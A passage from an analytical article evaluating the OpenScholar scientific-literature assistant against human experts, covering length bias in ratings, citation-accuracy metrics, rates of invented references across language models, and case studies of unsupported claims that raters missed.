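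A comparison with GPT-4o alone makes the result more convincing. GPT-4o's answers averaged 281 words and won or tied 46% of the time. The shortened OS-GPT4o answers, which came from the same language model, were only about 50 words longer but won or tied 29 percentage points more often. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and access to real papers is a much more likely explanation than 50 extra words.

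The team concludes that OpenScholar's better results are not merely due to length, which is a fair conclusion for OS-GPT4o. The preprint doesn't separate wins from ties in this test, but the scientists can have won only about 25% of the comparisons. They would have been level with OS-GPT4o only if half of all the verdicts were ties, and ties never exceeded 14% in the main experiment. Even if a quarter of the verdicts were ties, OS-GPT4o would have won twice as often as it lost.

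A more serious problem is that summarising also edits the answer. GPT-4o could keep the best material from a two-page answer and cut the repetition, whereas the scientists' answers were not edited this way. Judging by the scores, the editing may have helped.

| Quality (1 to 5) | Full OS-GPT4o answers | Shortened OS-GPT4o answers |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 4.47 | 4.5 |
| Coverage | 4.38 | 4.6 |
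| Relevance | 4.30 | 4.6 |

The rise in coverage is surprising, because a summary shouldn't contain more papers or more detail than the original. The 50 questions may have been easier than the rest, or the raters more generous. The preprint doesn't give the scientists' scores in this test, so we can't check whether those rose too. But raters may also have noticed the main points more easily in a shorter text. If so, much of the original answers' extra length didn't raise their coverage scores.

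The team could have made the test fairer by having GPT-4o edit the scientists' answers too, having OpenScholar write about 300 words from the start, or asking some scientists for 700 words. But OpenScholar users can have a language model shorten an answer in seconds, so the summaries are something a reader could get.

The biggest gap in the test is that the team didn't shorten OS-8B's answers. OS-8B's lead over the scientists was much smaller than OS-GPT4o's, so a modest length bias could account for all of it. Length would explain the whole lead if it tipped just seven in every 100 verdicts from the scientists to OS-8B, compared with about 23 for OS-GPT4o. Shortening might also hurt OS-8B more, because coverage was the only one of the three qualities on which it beat the scientists. The test therefore doesn't show whether OS-8B would match the scientists at equal length.

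### What the raters' reasons can tell us

Raters mentioned coverage most often in the 59 comments the team sampled, but this is weaker evidence for the team's explanation than it seems, because the team had no category for length and counted some comments about length as coverage. The published examples of coverage comments include complaints that an answer was "too concise" or "too short and concise".

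Raters may also not know why they prefer an answer. Someone swayed by length would probably say they chose the longer answer because it was more comprehensive. So counting the reasons raters gave can't rule out length bias, even if many mention coverage.

Raters often wrote that both the shortened OpenScholar answers and the scientists' answers, at around 300 words each, could have been better with more detail. This suggests that some of the appeal of OpenScholar's full answers came from detail that helped the reader, though it doesn't show that 700 words was the right length.

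### When is extra coverage worth having?

Extra coverage is useful when it helps answer the question. A request for papers on a topic or ways to do something has many valid answers, and a reader is usually better off with five than with three. Asked about cooling levitated nanoparticles, OS-GPT4o described a method the scientist had left out, in which a machine-learning algorithm adjusts the electrical force that slows a charged particle. A physicist choosing a method would want to know about it. But the same answer contains remarks that add very little, such as the warning that the equipment for another method "can be technically demanding".

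Raters can find it hard to tell the two kinds of length apart. One question was whether microcapsules, tiny shells that can carry drugs or cells, can cross the blood–brain barrier. OS-GPT4o's answer also discussed modified viruses, branching molecules called dendrimers, and mannitol, a sugar alcohol that temporarily opens the barrier. None of these is a microcapsule, yet the rater gave the answer 5 for both coverage and relevance. The scientist's answer also strayed from the question, discussing bacteria and plastic particles, and got 4 for both.

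Straying off topic seems to be a common weakness of AI research tools. Hwang and colleagues report that these tools do it more often than they make things up. ScholarQA-CS2, the successor to the OpenScholar team's computer science questions, therefore includes a relevance score. An LLM judge flags every paragraph that doesn't directly address the question, and the score is the share of paragraphs it doesn't flag. If experts did the same with the 108 human answers and OpenScholar's answers to the same questions, we would know how much of the extra text was on topic.

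Citations can also make an answer look more thorough than it is. OS-GPT4o's answers were two and a half times as long as the scientists' but had only 1.6 times as many citations, so much of the extra length was explanation. OS-8B had more than three times as many citations as the scientists, an average of 21.6 compared with six. The preprint describes these figures as numbers of cited articles, but OS-8B's average probably includes repeats. When the team counted invented references on other questions, OS-8B cited fewer than ten papers per answer in computer science and about six in biomedicine. In the printed part of its answer on synthetic data, five of the eight citations are to the same paper. The scientists' average may include repeats too, so it is unclear how many more papers OS-8B covered.

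Studies disagree about whether repeated or unnecessary citations win votes. *OmniScientist* (2025) analysed votes on literature reviews and found that answers with more citations consistently did better. The researchers attribute this to a visual bias, in which people associate frequent references with expertise. They call one answer's five citations far too few for a literature review, and the scientists in the OpenScholar experiment averaged only six.

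Zhao and colleagues found that the number of citations had little effect on how researchers voted on SciArena. Citations that supported the text made an answer more likely to win, while irrelevant or contradictory ones made it less likely. Hou and colleagues found that people on both SciArena and ResearchQA preferred fewer citations overall but a wider spread of sources. If OpenScholar's raters judged the same way, OS-8B gained little from citing the same papers repeatedly, and it mattered more whether its citations supported what it wrote.

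## Are OpenScholar's citations as accurate as the scientists'?

On the team's automatic test, OS-8B's citations scored almost exactly the same as the scientists', and OS-GPT4o's scored about five points lower. In their abstract, Asai and colleagues describe OpenScholar's citation accuracy as "on par with human experts". The test behind that claim checks whether the cited paper exists and supports the sentence, but not whether it is a sensible paper to cite, which also matters to readers.

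### Do the cited papers exist?

The team checked whether the papers each system cited exist. The table gives the average number of papers cited per answer and the share that were invented.

| Model | Computer science: papers cited | Computer science: invented | Biomedicine: papers cited | Biomedicine: invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-8B | 9.65 | 0% | 6.25 | 0% |
| GPT-4o alone | 5.74 | 78.7% | 5.24 | 94.8% |
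| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 5.20 | 92.1% | 5.58 | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B alone | 6.14 | 78.1% | 6.98 | 96.6% |

In biomedicine, GPT-4o alone cited about one real paper in every four answers. The preprint's abstract says 78–90% of GPT-4o's citations were invented, which doesn't match the 94.8% in the table. The results section gives 78–98% for GPT-4o and the Llama models together, which does fit. Times Higher Education quoted both ranges from the Nature paper, so the mismatch seems to remain in the published version. The abstract's range, which most coverage repeated, makes GPT-4o look slightly better than it was.

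OS-8B cited no made-up papers, largely because each of OpenScholar's reference numbers points to a retrieved passage. The model doesn't have to recall a title or a list of authors. If it picks the wrong number, it cites the wrong paper, but that paper still exists.

This protection is incomplete because the model can still mention a paper from memory in its text, as Asai warned. The preprint's count also leaves out OS-GPT4o, but Times Higher Education reported that the Nature study found no invented references from either version. The team published no count for the scientists, who had to document every source and are unlikely to have invented any.

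About a fifth of GPT-4o's computer science references were real papers, but most of those papers' abstracts didn't support what it had written.

### Does the paper support the sentence?

To check whether the cited passages supported the claims, the team used a version of FLAN-T5-XL, a small language model from Google, that other researchers had trained to compare claims with sources. It classifies each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it, or doing neither. The team skipped sentences of fewer than 50 characters, since these are often headings.

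The verdicts produce two scores, which the team defined in the same way as an earlier study of AI citations:

Citation recall = supported sentences ÷ sentences that need support

Citation precision = citations that help to support their sentence ÷ all citations

A citation helps if it supports the sentence by itself, or if the sentence's other citations would not be enough without it. Recall falls when an answer leaves claims without support, and precision falls when it adds citations that do no work. F1 combines the two:

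F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose an answer has five sentences that the checker treats as needing support.

| Sentence | Citations | Supported? | Citations that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduces an experiment | None | No | – |
| 2. Gives its result | [1] supports it | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 3. Describes another method | [2] supports it, [3] is only on a related topic | Yes | 1 of 2 |
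| 4. Compares the two methods | [4] doesn't compare them | No | 0 of 1 |
| 5. Explains why the topic matters | None | No | – |

Two of the five sentences are supported by their citations, so recall is 40%. Two of the four citations help support a sentence, so precision is 50%. F1 is 2 × 50 × 40 ÷ 90, or about 44%.

The invented answer would have scored slightly better than the scientists. These are the preprint's results on the 108 questions from the expert comparison, with the scientists' F1 calculated from their other two scores.

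| Who wrote the answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 44.4 | 41.5 | 42.9 |
| OS-8B | 42.5 | 43.2 | 42.8 |
| OS-GPT4o | 38.0 | 37.1 | 37.5 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| PaperQA2 | 53.1 | 42.2 | 47.2 |

### What does "on par" mean here?

The claim is true of OS-8B on this measure. OS-GPT4o, the version that raters preferred to the scientists 70% of the time, scored lower than the scientists on both precision and recall. Asai and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, but their abstract refers only to "OpenScholar". Nature Asia likewise called OpenScholar's citation accuracy similar to that of human experts, and the University of Washington put the claim in its headline. OS-8B's lead over the scientists in raters' preferences may be due to chance, but readers could easily conclude that one system both matched the scientists' citations and clearly beat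 their answers.

The scores are also surprisingly low. The checker marked more than half of the scientists' citations as not supporting their sentences, even though the scientists had copied out a supporting paragraph for each one. Either the scientists cited badly or the measure is too strict.

Asai and colleagues think this measure may be too strict, because it scores each sentence separately and the supporting citation is often in a neighbouring sentence. For example, the scientist's answer on the Casimir force describes the set-up of a 2017 experiment in three sentences and cites the paper only after the third. A human reader would understand that the citation covers all three, but the measure would count the first two as unsupported.

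This explains low recall better than low precision. In the invented answer above, counting citation [1] for the first sentence as well would raise recall from 40% to 60%, but precision would stay at 50%. Precision falls only if a citation is attached to a sentence it doesn't support, perhaps because it belongs to the previous sentence.

Some of the remaining failures may be the checker's mistakes, because citations are difficult to check automatically. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, mention an earlier test in which even a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task scored only 80%. The OpenScholar preprint reports no test of its checker on the scientists' citations, and the team left a detailed human analysis of citation accuracy to future work.

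Random mistakes would also make the differences between systems look smaller than they are. Suppose the checker misjudges 20% of supported sentences and 20% of unsupported ones. An answer with support for 80% of its sentences would score 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and one with support for 60% would score 56%. The 20-point gap would shrink to 12. On the same assumption, OS-GPT4o's recall would be about seven points below the scientists', rather than the measured 4.4.

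The checker may also favour OpenScholar over the scientists, though nobody has tested this. A sentence that closely paraphrases one passage is easy to verify, and a system that writes from retrieved passages will probably produce many such sentences. A scientist is more likely to combine several papers or draw a conclusion that none of them states outright.

### Citation scores on the other questions

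The team could run the same check on questions without human answers. The table gives F1 for the four sets of questions that need several papers.

| System | Computer science | Expert comparison | Biomedicine | Neuroscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved passages | 26.1 | 25.3 | 38.0 | 36.8 |
| OS-8B | 47.9 | 42.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 |
| GPT-4o with retrieved passages | 31.1 | 31.5 | 36.3 | 21.9 |
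| OS-GPT4o | 39.5 | 37.5 | 51.5 | 43.5 |
| OpenScholar with Llama 3.1 70B | 45.9 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 63.1 |
| PaperQA2 | 48.0 | 47.2 | 56.7 | 56.0 |

The full pipeline scored higher on every set than plain retrieval using the same or a similar language model, often by more than ten points. This is better evidence for OpenScholar's design than the tie with the scientists, because any bias in the checker should affect both versions similarly.

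OS-8B beat PaperQA2, OpenScholar's main rival, in correctness, but PaperQA2 had clearly better citation scores on two of these sets and was within a point of OS-8B on the other two. Asai and colleagues point out that PaperQA2's answers are often short and cite few papers. The answers averaged 167 words and about three citations in the expert comparison set, and an answer that makes few claims is less likely to include an unsupported one.

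OpenScholar with the larger Llama model scored 54.7 on the questions from the expert comparison, nearly 12 points above the scientists. The gap may mean that it cited more carefully than they did, or that the measure favors writing in which every sentence relies on one source. Raters never saw this version's answers, so we don't know what they would have thought of its citations.

OS-GPT4o's lower scores also seem to be connected with how it writes. Its F1 was higher than OS-8B's on the three single-paper question sets (77.1 to 68.9 on PubMedQA, for example), but lower on three of the four sets with long answers, where it wrote far more text per citation. Introductions, transitions and concluding remarks lower recall if the checker treats them as claims.

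The newer ScholarQA-CS2 benchmark handles some of these problems better. According to Hwang and colleagues, its LLM judge reads a whole section, lists the claims and matches each with its citations, so a citation no longer has to be in the same sentence as the claim it supports. A citation counts towards precision even if it supports only part of a claim. When a system gives a paper's title but no text from it, the judge can award half credit.

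### Did OpenScholar choose the right papers?

A citation can pass the support check and still be a poor choice. For example, a minor paper that repeats a famous result in its introduction supports a sentence about that result as well as the original paper does. Precision and recall don't distinguish between the two, so the raters' comments are the only evidence of whether the citations were well chosen.

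Asai and colleagues report complaints in those comments that the papers OpenScholar suggested were sometimes outdated, or less relevant than more representative work. The rater who complained about OS-GPT4o's sources on cooling levitated nanoparticles said it cited theoretical papers when introducing experimental techniques. It cited one of them, on the theory of cooling with an optical cavity, as a source for a different method, feedback cooling. That paper may well describe feedback cooling in passing, and the checker would then accept the citation, but a physicist who wanted to try the method would need papers that report experiments.

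OS-8B's answer about the latest work on search models has a similar weakness. Most of its references with a date are from 2021 and 2022, while the scientist relied mainly on papers from 2023 and 2024.

The design of the search probably contributed to this. The default collection ended in January 2023, and the extra search through Semantic Scholar took the most cited papers for each set of keywords. OpenScholar also used citation counts when ranking passages for the language model. These counts help filter out obscure work but can favour older papers, which have had more time to collect citations. When the team tried the newer edition of the collection, the search returned many papers from 2023 and 2024, so some of the problem was easy to fix. For the rest, the team suggests using publication dates and the citation network.

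It is hard to tell how common these complaints were. Few of the comments the team analysed gave citations as a key reason for a preference, and the team didn't ask raters to score the choice of papers separately. The scientists probably had an advantage here, since they knew their fields and could search for recent work, but the preprint has no figures to confirm it.

### How often do newer models get citations wrong?

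GPT-4o is now an old model. Turner (2026), in *OpenScholar Synthesizes Scientific Literature and Reduces Hallucitations*, wrote that the leading models in spring 2026 invented fewer references, but this was based only on personal experience, and larger tests are less reassuring.

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models without web search could supply the reference removed from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers. Across all models, 55% of the responses were invented references. Among responses from the five models released in 2026, 35% were invented and 32% were correct in every detail. In references to real papers, the most common error was a correct first author followed by invented co-authors.

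Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest share of invented references, 10%, partly because it declined to answer about half the time. When it did answer, it invented 21% of its references. Declining is the better response for a model that can't look anything up, but only two of the 26 models declined often.

These rates depend on the task, so the OpenScholar team's figures are not a general error rate for GPT-4o. In the same study, GPT-4o named a real paper with a working identifier in 47% of its responses, so it invented at most 53%, compared with 94.8% in the OpenScholar team's biomedical test. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on mental health in which GPT-4o invented only 6% of references on major depression, but 28–29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. The OpenScholar team's questions were often narrow, which may partly explain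 why GPT-4o did so badly on them.

In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in 40 areas of computer science. The share of citations the models invented also varied, from 14% to 95% depending on the model.

Some of these invented references end up in scientists' own papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references and estimated that 2025 papers in four large collections contain about 147,000 invented ones. Invented references were still a small share of the total, between 0.2% and 1.9% in August 2025, depending on the collection. The scientists who wrote answers for the OpenScholar study were not allowed to use language models, so their answers reflect a way of citing that is becoming less common.

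Many current systems search the web before they answer, which makes them a fairer comparison with OpenScholar. Searching reduces invented citations but doesn't eliminate them. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested ten systems, most of them from 2025, and found that 3–13% of the web addresses the systems cited had probably never existed. They counted an address as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. Google's deep research tool had the highest rate and OpenAI's had one of the lowest. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's tool may cite only pages it has visited, which would be similar to OpenScholar's approach.

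Invented web addresses are also easy to catch. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of broken links in the models' final answers fell below 1%.

Citing a source that supports the claim is much harder than citing one that exists. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models with web search, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page, but an LLM judged that the page supported the facts in the sentence only 39–77% of the time. Their method lets a citation at the end of a passage cover the uncited sentences before it, so the strictness that the OpenScholar team described can't explain these results. The percentages aren't comparable with OpenScholar's because the questions, sources and judges were different.

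As Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links remained as reliable and relevant as before. The researchers think models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources. In the OpenScholar tests, the small Llama model's citation F1 also fell with more passages, to as low as 10, while the version with extra training stayed at around 40.

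## Did the experts notice factual errors?

The raters' task did not require them to look for factual errors, although they knew their fields and so were better able than an automatic checker to spot them. None of the four scales measured accuracy. For relevance, raters judged whether an answer's points would "satisfy your information needs if they are factual", wording that encourages a rater to assume the points are true.

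Asai and colleagues write that raters may have focused on the overall quality of the writing instead of carefully checking facts and citations, and they leave a closer human analysis of accuracy to future work. They also warn that OpenScholar's answers may contain inaccurate or unsupported statements, particularly those from OS-8B, because the small model has less scientific knowledge and is worse at following instructions.

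No rater called a statement false in the published comments. The team sorted a sample of comments by reason, and none of its categories was for factual errors. Comments were optional, so raters may have noticed errors without mentioning them.

The preprint includes five of the pairs, each with a rater's scores and reason, but truncates some of the AI answers. The scores below are for organisation, relevance and coverage, in that order.

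| Question | AI system | Scientist's scores | AI's scores | Rater preferred | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to cool levitated nanoparticles | OS-GPT4o | 5, 5, 4 | 5, 4, 5 | AI | More detail from more sources |
| Whether microcapsules can cross the blood–brain barrier | OS-GPT4o | 4, 4, 4 | 3, 5, 5 | AI | Lists capsules that could cross |
| Papers on synthetic data for hard reasoning problems | OS-8B | 5, 4, 2 | 5, 4, 4 | AI | More detail about more papers |
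| Latest language models for passage retrieval | OS-8B | 5, 4, 3 | 5, 5, 5 | AI, slightly | Broader, and better for a novice |
| Recent experiments on the Casimir force | OS-GPT4o | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 4, 5 | Scientist | AI's experiments are too old |

The AI answers on microcapsules and passage retrieval both scored 5 for coverage and beat the scientists' answers, but they make important claims that their sources don't support.

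### Do the microcapsules cross the barrier?

The blood–brain barrier keeps most substances in the blood from entering the brain. When asked whether microcapsules can cross it, OS-GPT4o said they can. Its first example was capsules 100–200 micrometres across, made of alginate, a gel from seaweed. It cited two papers, and the details match the abstract of one of them, *Development of small alginate microcapsules for recombinant gene product delivery* (Ross and Chang, 2002).

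Ross and Chang wanted to implant capsules in the brains of mice with a needle, not get them through the blood-brain barrier (BBB). They chose a size of 100–200 micrometres because these were the smallest evenly sized, cell-filled capsules that would pass through a needle with an inner diameter of 500 micrometres. Their abstract describes implantation as a way to "bypass the blood-brain barrier", meaning to go around it. OS-GPT4o also used the word "bypass" at first, but then wrote that the capsules' strength is crucial "during and after crossing the BBB".

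The answer also presents these capsules as an effective way to deliver treatments to the brain. In their abstract, Ross and Chang report only laboratory results and conclude that the capsules deserve testing in animals. In a related study, *Delivery of Recombinant Gene Products to the Central Nervous System*, alginate capsules delivered a gene product to the brains of rodents, but only after researchers implanted them there.

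OS-GPT4o's next example, capsules of alginate and lipids, has the same problem, and a reader could see it without opening the source. According to the answer, the capsules help cells survive "after transplantation into the brain", but capsules transplanted into the brain don't have to cross the barrier.

In a later example, OS-GPT4o probably presented an invention from a story as an experimental result. It wrote that capsules coated with certain proteins "have shown efficacy" and can cross the blood-brain barrier to release their contents in the brain. It cited "K. Timmis et al. 2020", which is probably *Microbiome Yarns*, a fictional dialogue about microbiology. In the story, a character called Jilly puts an engineered bacterium into microcapsules and coats them with proteins that let them cross from the blood into the brain.

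The rater had reason to doubt that the alginate capsules could reach the brain. The scientist had written that nanoparticles of 10–100 nanometres work best for this, and the capsules are at least a thousand times wider. Yet the rater preferred OS-GPT4o's answer because it listed microcapsules that they thought could get through.

The scientist also made a doubtful claim, citing *Micro- and Nanoplastics Breach the Blood–Brain Barrier (BBB)* (Kopatz, Wen and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that "micron-scale" plastic particles cross the barrier. But the answer lists three particle sizes and describes only one as reaching the brain, 0.293 micrometres, which is well below a micron. This is a smaller error than mistaking an implant for a capsule that crosses the barrier by itself, but the rater didn't mention it either.

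### Figures that aren't in the papers

Passage retrieval is the kind of search OpenScholar itself relies on. The question was about auto-regressive language models, which process text from left to right and predict what comes next. It asked for the latest work on adapting them for retrieval and for a comparison with bi-directional encoders, which interpret each word using the words before and after it.

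OS-8B answered the second part with numbers that it attributed to two papers. One is *ERNIE-Search* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), from the Chinese company Baidu. The other, cited as "Kun Luo et al. 2024", is almost certainly *Large Language Models as Foundations for Next-Gen Dense Retrieval* (Luo, Qin and colleagues, 2024), which compares more than 15 models as the basis for a search system.

| OS-8B's claim | What the cited paper reports |
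|---|---|
| On the "Natural News" dataset, ERNIE-Search has a ranking loss of 0.0104, against 0.0167 for a bi-directional method | No such dataset or figures. Lu and colleagues tested on two other sets, MS MARCO and Natural Questions |
| On the same dataset, a large language model has a loss of 0.0085, against 0.0131 for a bi-directional method | No such dataset or figures |
| The bi-directional method has a loss of 0.0156 on that dataset | No such dataset or figures |
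| ERNIE-Search is an auto-regressive model | A dual-encoder, which Lu and colleagues never call auto-regressive |
| Large language models do better than bi-directional encoders | Luo and colleagues found this in their own tests |

The fourth claim wrongly contrasts ERNIE-Search with bi-directional models. ERNIE-Search is a dual-encoder, also called a bi-encoder, the type of model OpenScholar uses for its first search. Lu and colleagues trained it to imitate slower models that compare the question and the passage in more detail. ERNIE-Search takes its summary of a text from a marker at the beginning. In a model that works only from left to right, that marker would carry no information about the words after it, so ERNIE-Search must be bi-directional.

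OS-8B got the general conclusion right. Luo and colleagues scored models by how high they ranked the first relevant passage, with 100 as a perfect score. On MS MARCO, a set of web searches, the best of the older encoders scored 37.6. Google's Gemma scored 39.8 with less than half as many parameters, and the largest language model they tested scored 42.6.

The larger version of ERNIE-Search had already scored 41.4 on the same measure and test questions in 2022, ahead of some of the language models in the later study. The two teams trained their models differently, so the comparison isn't fair, but it suggests a smaller gap than the one described for OS-8B.

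A careful reader could have suspected errors without opening either paper, because OS-8B's answer gives two different losses for the bi-directional method on the same dataset, 0.0131 and 0.0156, and attributes both to the same study. The sentences with the first two pairs of figures also have no citation of their own, although OpenScholar's last step is supposed to add missing citations. OS-8B cited no invented papers in the team's count, but it can still make up results for real ones.

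The scientist's answer gives no scores, but its choice of models is better supported. It highlights four models, and Luo and colleagues discuss three of them as important examples of language models adapted for retrieval. The scientist got one name slightly wrong, writing "E5-Mixtral" instead of E5-mistral.

The rater slightly preferred OS-8B's broader answer because the question seemed to come from a novice. That would be a reasonable way to choose if both answers were accurate. However, OS-8B's answer wrongly presented Natural News as a dataset that retrieval researchers usually test on, an error a novice is especially unlikely to notice.

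### Slips that cost little

In the pair on synthetic data, the rater undercounted the scientist's papers and gave OS-8B 5 for organisation even though it listed MathGenie twice. Both answers got 4 for relevance, which is also questionable. The question asked for hard reasoning problems, and the scientist named two projects that generate difficult mathematics problems, WizardMath and MetaMath. One of the four papers in the printed part of OS-8B's list is instead about models that process images.

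OS-GPT4o's answer on cooling nanoparticles cites "its simplicity" as a strength of parametric feedback cooling, but two sentences later lists sophisticated electronics and precise calibration as requirements of the same method. It also gives a pressure of 10⁻⁵ with no unit, at least in the printed version. The answer received a 5 for organisation, although the guidelines reserve that score for answers without contradictions.

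The two answers also disagree about cold damping, another way to slow the particle. The scientist's answer describes it as shifting the position of the light trap, while OS-GPT4o's describes it as using electrodes to push a charged particle. Both cite a 2022 paper by Vijayan and colleagues, and OS-GPT4o's also cites a 2018 paper. There may be two versions of the technique, but a rater would have had to check the papers to know whether each answer described its source correctly. In their comment, the rater criticised OS-GPT4o's choice of papers but didn't mention the disagreement.

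Some statements that seem to contradict each other actually agree. In describing cooling with an optical cavity, the scientist refers to a red-detuned laser and OS-GPT4o to a blue-detuned cavity. Both mean that the laser's frequency is lower than the cavity's. Someone without the right background could easily have marked one of the answers wrong.

### The rater who rejected the longer answer

The scientist won only one of the five pairs, the one on the Casimir force. OS-GPT4o described many experiments in detail, including measurements such as a relative error of about 1.75% at a separation of 62 nanometres, and the rater gave it 5 for organisation and coverage. But the question asked for recent experiments, and the rater found OS-GPT4o's too outdated. Its references that have a date are from 2006 to 2012, while the scientist's three experiments are from 2017, 2019 and 2021.

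Detail alone didn't persuade this rater. A full score for coverage didn't guarantee a win either, although the scientist had full marks on all three scales. Older sources decided this comparison but not the one for the question about passage retrieval, which also asked for the latest work. There the rater noticed that the scientist's sources were newer but still chose OS-8B.

Old sources are much easier to notice than false claims. Most references in the answer include the year, so a rater can see at a glance that a paper from 2006 isn't recent. To check whether a figure is in a paper, the rater has to open the paper, and with five minutes per pair, raters had little time for that.

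### How much can five examples show?

They show that an answer can get full marks on all three scales and win the comparison even when it contains invented figures on the point the question asked about. This weakness isn't limited to the small model, because OS-GPT4o wrote the answer about microcapsules.

Two of the five AI answers printed in the preprint are seriously flawed, but this doesn't show how common such errors are. The preprint doesn't explain how the team chose those five from the 324 AI answers. Even if the choice had been random, two out of five would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 5% to 85%. A full check of every claim in the other three answers might also find more seriously flawed ones.

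The examples also don't show that accurate raters would have changed the overall result. The scientists made mistakes too, and a thorough check might find many more. The errors found in these five human answers are less serious, but five answers are far too few for a general comparison.

Missed errors may still help OpenScholar more than the scientists. The coverage scale rewards additional information, and an expert who doesn't check a false detail could count it as additional information. OpenScholar's answers are at least twice as long on average, so if both sides made errors at the same rate per sentence, its answers would contain more errors and could get more credit for them.

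### How a study could test accuracy directly

The most direct method would be to check individual claims. Researchers could pick a few claims at random from each answer, hide who wrote them, and give each one to a specialist with the cited paper. The specialist would decide whether the paper supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it, and whether the claim is true to their knowledge. A second specialist could repeat some of the checks to show how often the two agree.

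A study could compare error rates by checking a few claims from each answer. Suppose 5% of the scientists' claims are false and 10% of an AI system's. The study would need about 430 claims from each side for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 threshold. With 108 answers on each side, that is four claims per answer, or somewhat more if errors tend to occur together in the same answers. Checking four claims per answer, 864 in total, would take 72 hours at five minutes each. That is more than the roughly 33 hours the original raters spent, if they made 400 evaluations of five minutes each, but less than the roughly 100 hours the scientists spent writing their answers.

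The specialists would also have to record how much each error matters. A misspelled model name and an invented result would each count as one false claim, but only the invented result would mislead someone choosing a method.

The team's automatic citation checker could help, because it already separates passages that contradict a claim from those that only fail to support it. The preprint doesn't report the two groups separately. Doing so would take little work, but the count of contradictions would miss some of the worst errors in these examples. The Natural News figures don't contradict anything in the papers, since neither paper mentions the dataset. If *Microbiome Yarns* is the source of the claim about coated capsules, the checker might well mark the citation as supported, because in the story the capsules do cross the barrier.

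Checking claims would show how many errors the answers contain, but not whether raters notice them. To test that, researchers could take answers that specialists had already checked, change a result or reverse a finding in some of them, and randomly assign raters to the original or the altered version. If both versions got similar scores and won equally often, the raters probably missed the errors.

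Researchers could also have raters compare the original pairs again. After choosing an answer as before, the raters would see a list of the errors that specialists had found in both answers, and choose again. If few changed their minds, the win rates would be a reasonable guide even though the raters hadn't checked the facts. If many switched from OpenScholar to the scientist, part of OpenScholar's lead would have depended on errors the raters had missed.

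## Do other expert comparisons reach the same result?

Since the OpenScholar experiment, models with built-in search have replaced GPT-4o. Turner pointed out in May 2026 that the published tests left out GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the deep research tools, so OpenScholar might no longer have an advantage.

Expert comparisons of newer AI systems with human work have had conflicting results. In *LitReview Arena*, experts preferred human literature reviews to AI ones more than three times as often as the reverse. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), former journal editors compared AI peer reviews with human ones and usually chose the AI review.

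### OpenScholar and its successors against newer systems

Most tests that compare OpenScholar or Ai2's later systems with newer rivals use automatic scores. Singh and colleagues used an LLM judge to compare Scholar QA with OS-GPT4o, and AstaBench used one to score Asta Scholar QA.

*DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), another automatic benchmark, tested OpenScholar, running on Meta's Llama 4, alongside several search agents and OpenAI's Deep Research. The human-written texts it uses as models average 497 words and 23 different references, while OpenScholar's average 483 words and nine references. People can evidently cite far more widely than the scientists in the 108-question experiment did, whose answers had fewer citations than OpenScholar's.

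*ScholarEval* (2025), a study of systems that assess research ideas, tested DR Tulu, an Ai2 model that searches in several steps. A check for invalid references flagged none of DR Tulu's and about 1% of OpenAI Deep Research's, though the true rates may be higher. An LLM judge compared both tools with the study's own system but not with each other, so the results don't show whether experts would prefer DR Tulu or Deep Research.

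In a small study by Zhao and colleagues, several of whom work at Ai2, four researchers from different fields tested Ai2's newer search technology. They used the team's platform, SciArena, which finds papers for its AI answers with the search part of Scholar QA. Each researcher spent an hour with SciArena and several commercial products, all in their May 2025 versions. They found SciArena's citations more relevant than those of ChatGPT and Perplexity, which sometimes cited blogs or news articles. The deep research tools from OpenAI and Google did about as well as SciArena on well-defined questions. They were slower, but their longer reports sometimes had more useful information on exploratory questions. The study was too small to settle which product is best, and the participants knew which one they were using.

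SciArena's votes are much stronger evidence about the language models themselves. Zhao and colleagues had a second expert judge 400 of the comparisons, and the two experts gave the same verdict 82% of the time. In January 2026, OpenAI's o3 had the highest rating, 1,151, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a gap between two ratings implies a win rate:

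Expected win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

Here, the gap is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. GPT-4o isn't on the list, but OpenAI's later GPT-4.1 had a rating of 1,019, so o3 should win about 68% of its comparisons with GPT-4.1. Both models in a pair work from the same papers, so the difference comes from how they use those papers. OpenScholar's pipeline might therefore do better with a newer model than it did with GPT-4o, although an upgrade doesn't always help, since Asta Scholar QA scored lower on AstaBench with GPT-5. SciArena has no human answers, so its votes can't show whether any of these models writes better answers than a scientist.

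### Experts preferred human literature reviews

*LitReview Arena* took its topics from widely cited surveys of AI research and recruited 105 researchers to judge drafts on topics they knew. The researchers compared two drafts at a time on four qualities and on overall usefulness as a starting point, making about 3,000 judgements. AI systems won 23% of their comparisons with human drafts (208 of the 904 that had a clear winner).

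The systems included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and three deep research tools, all much newer than the GPT-4o in OpenScholar's experiment. GPT-5.2 had the highest overall rating of any AI system. The last column applies the Elo formula to its ratings.

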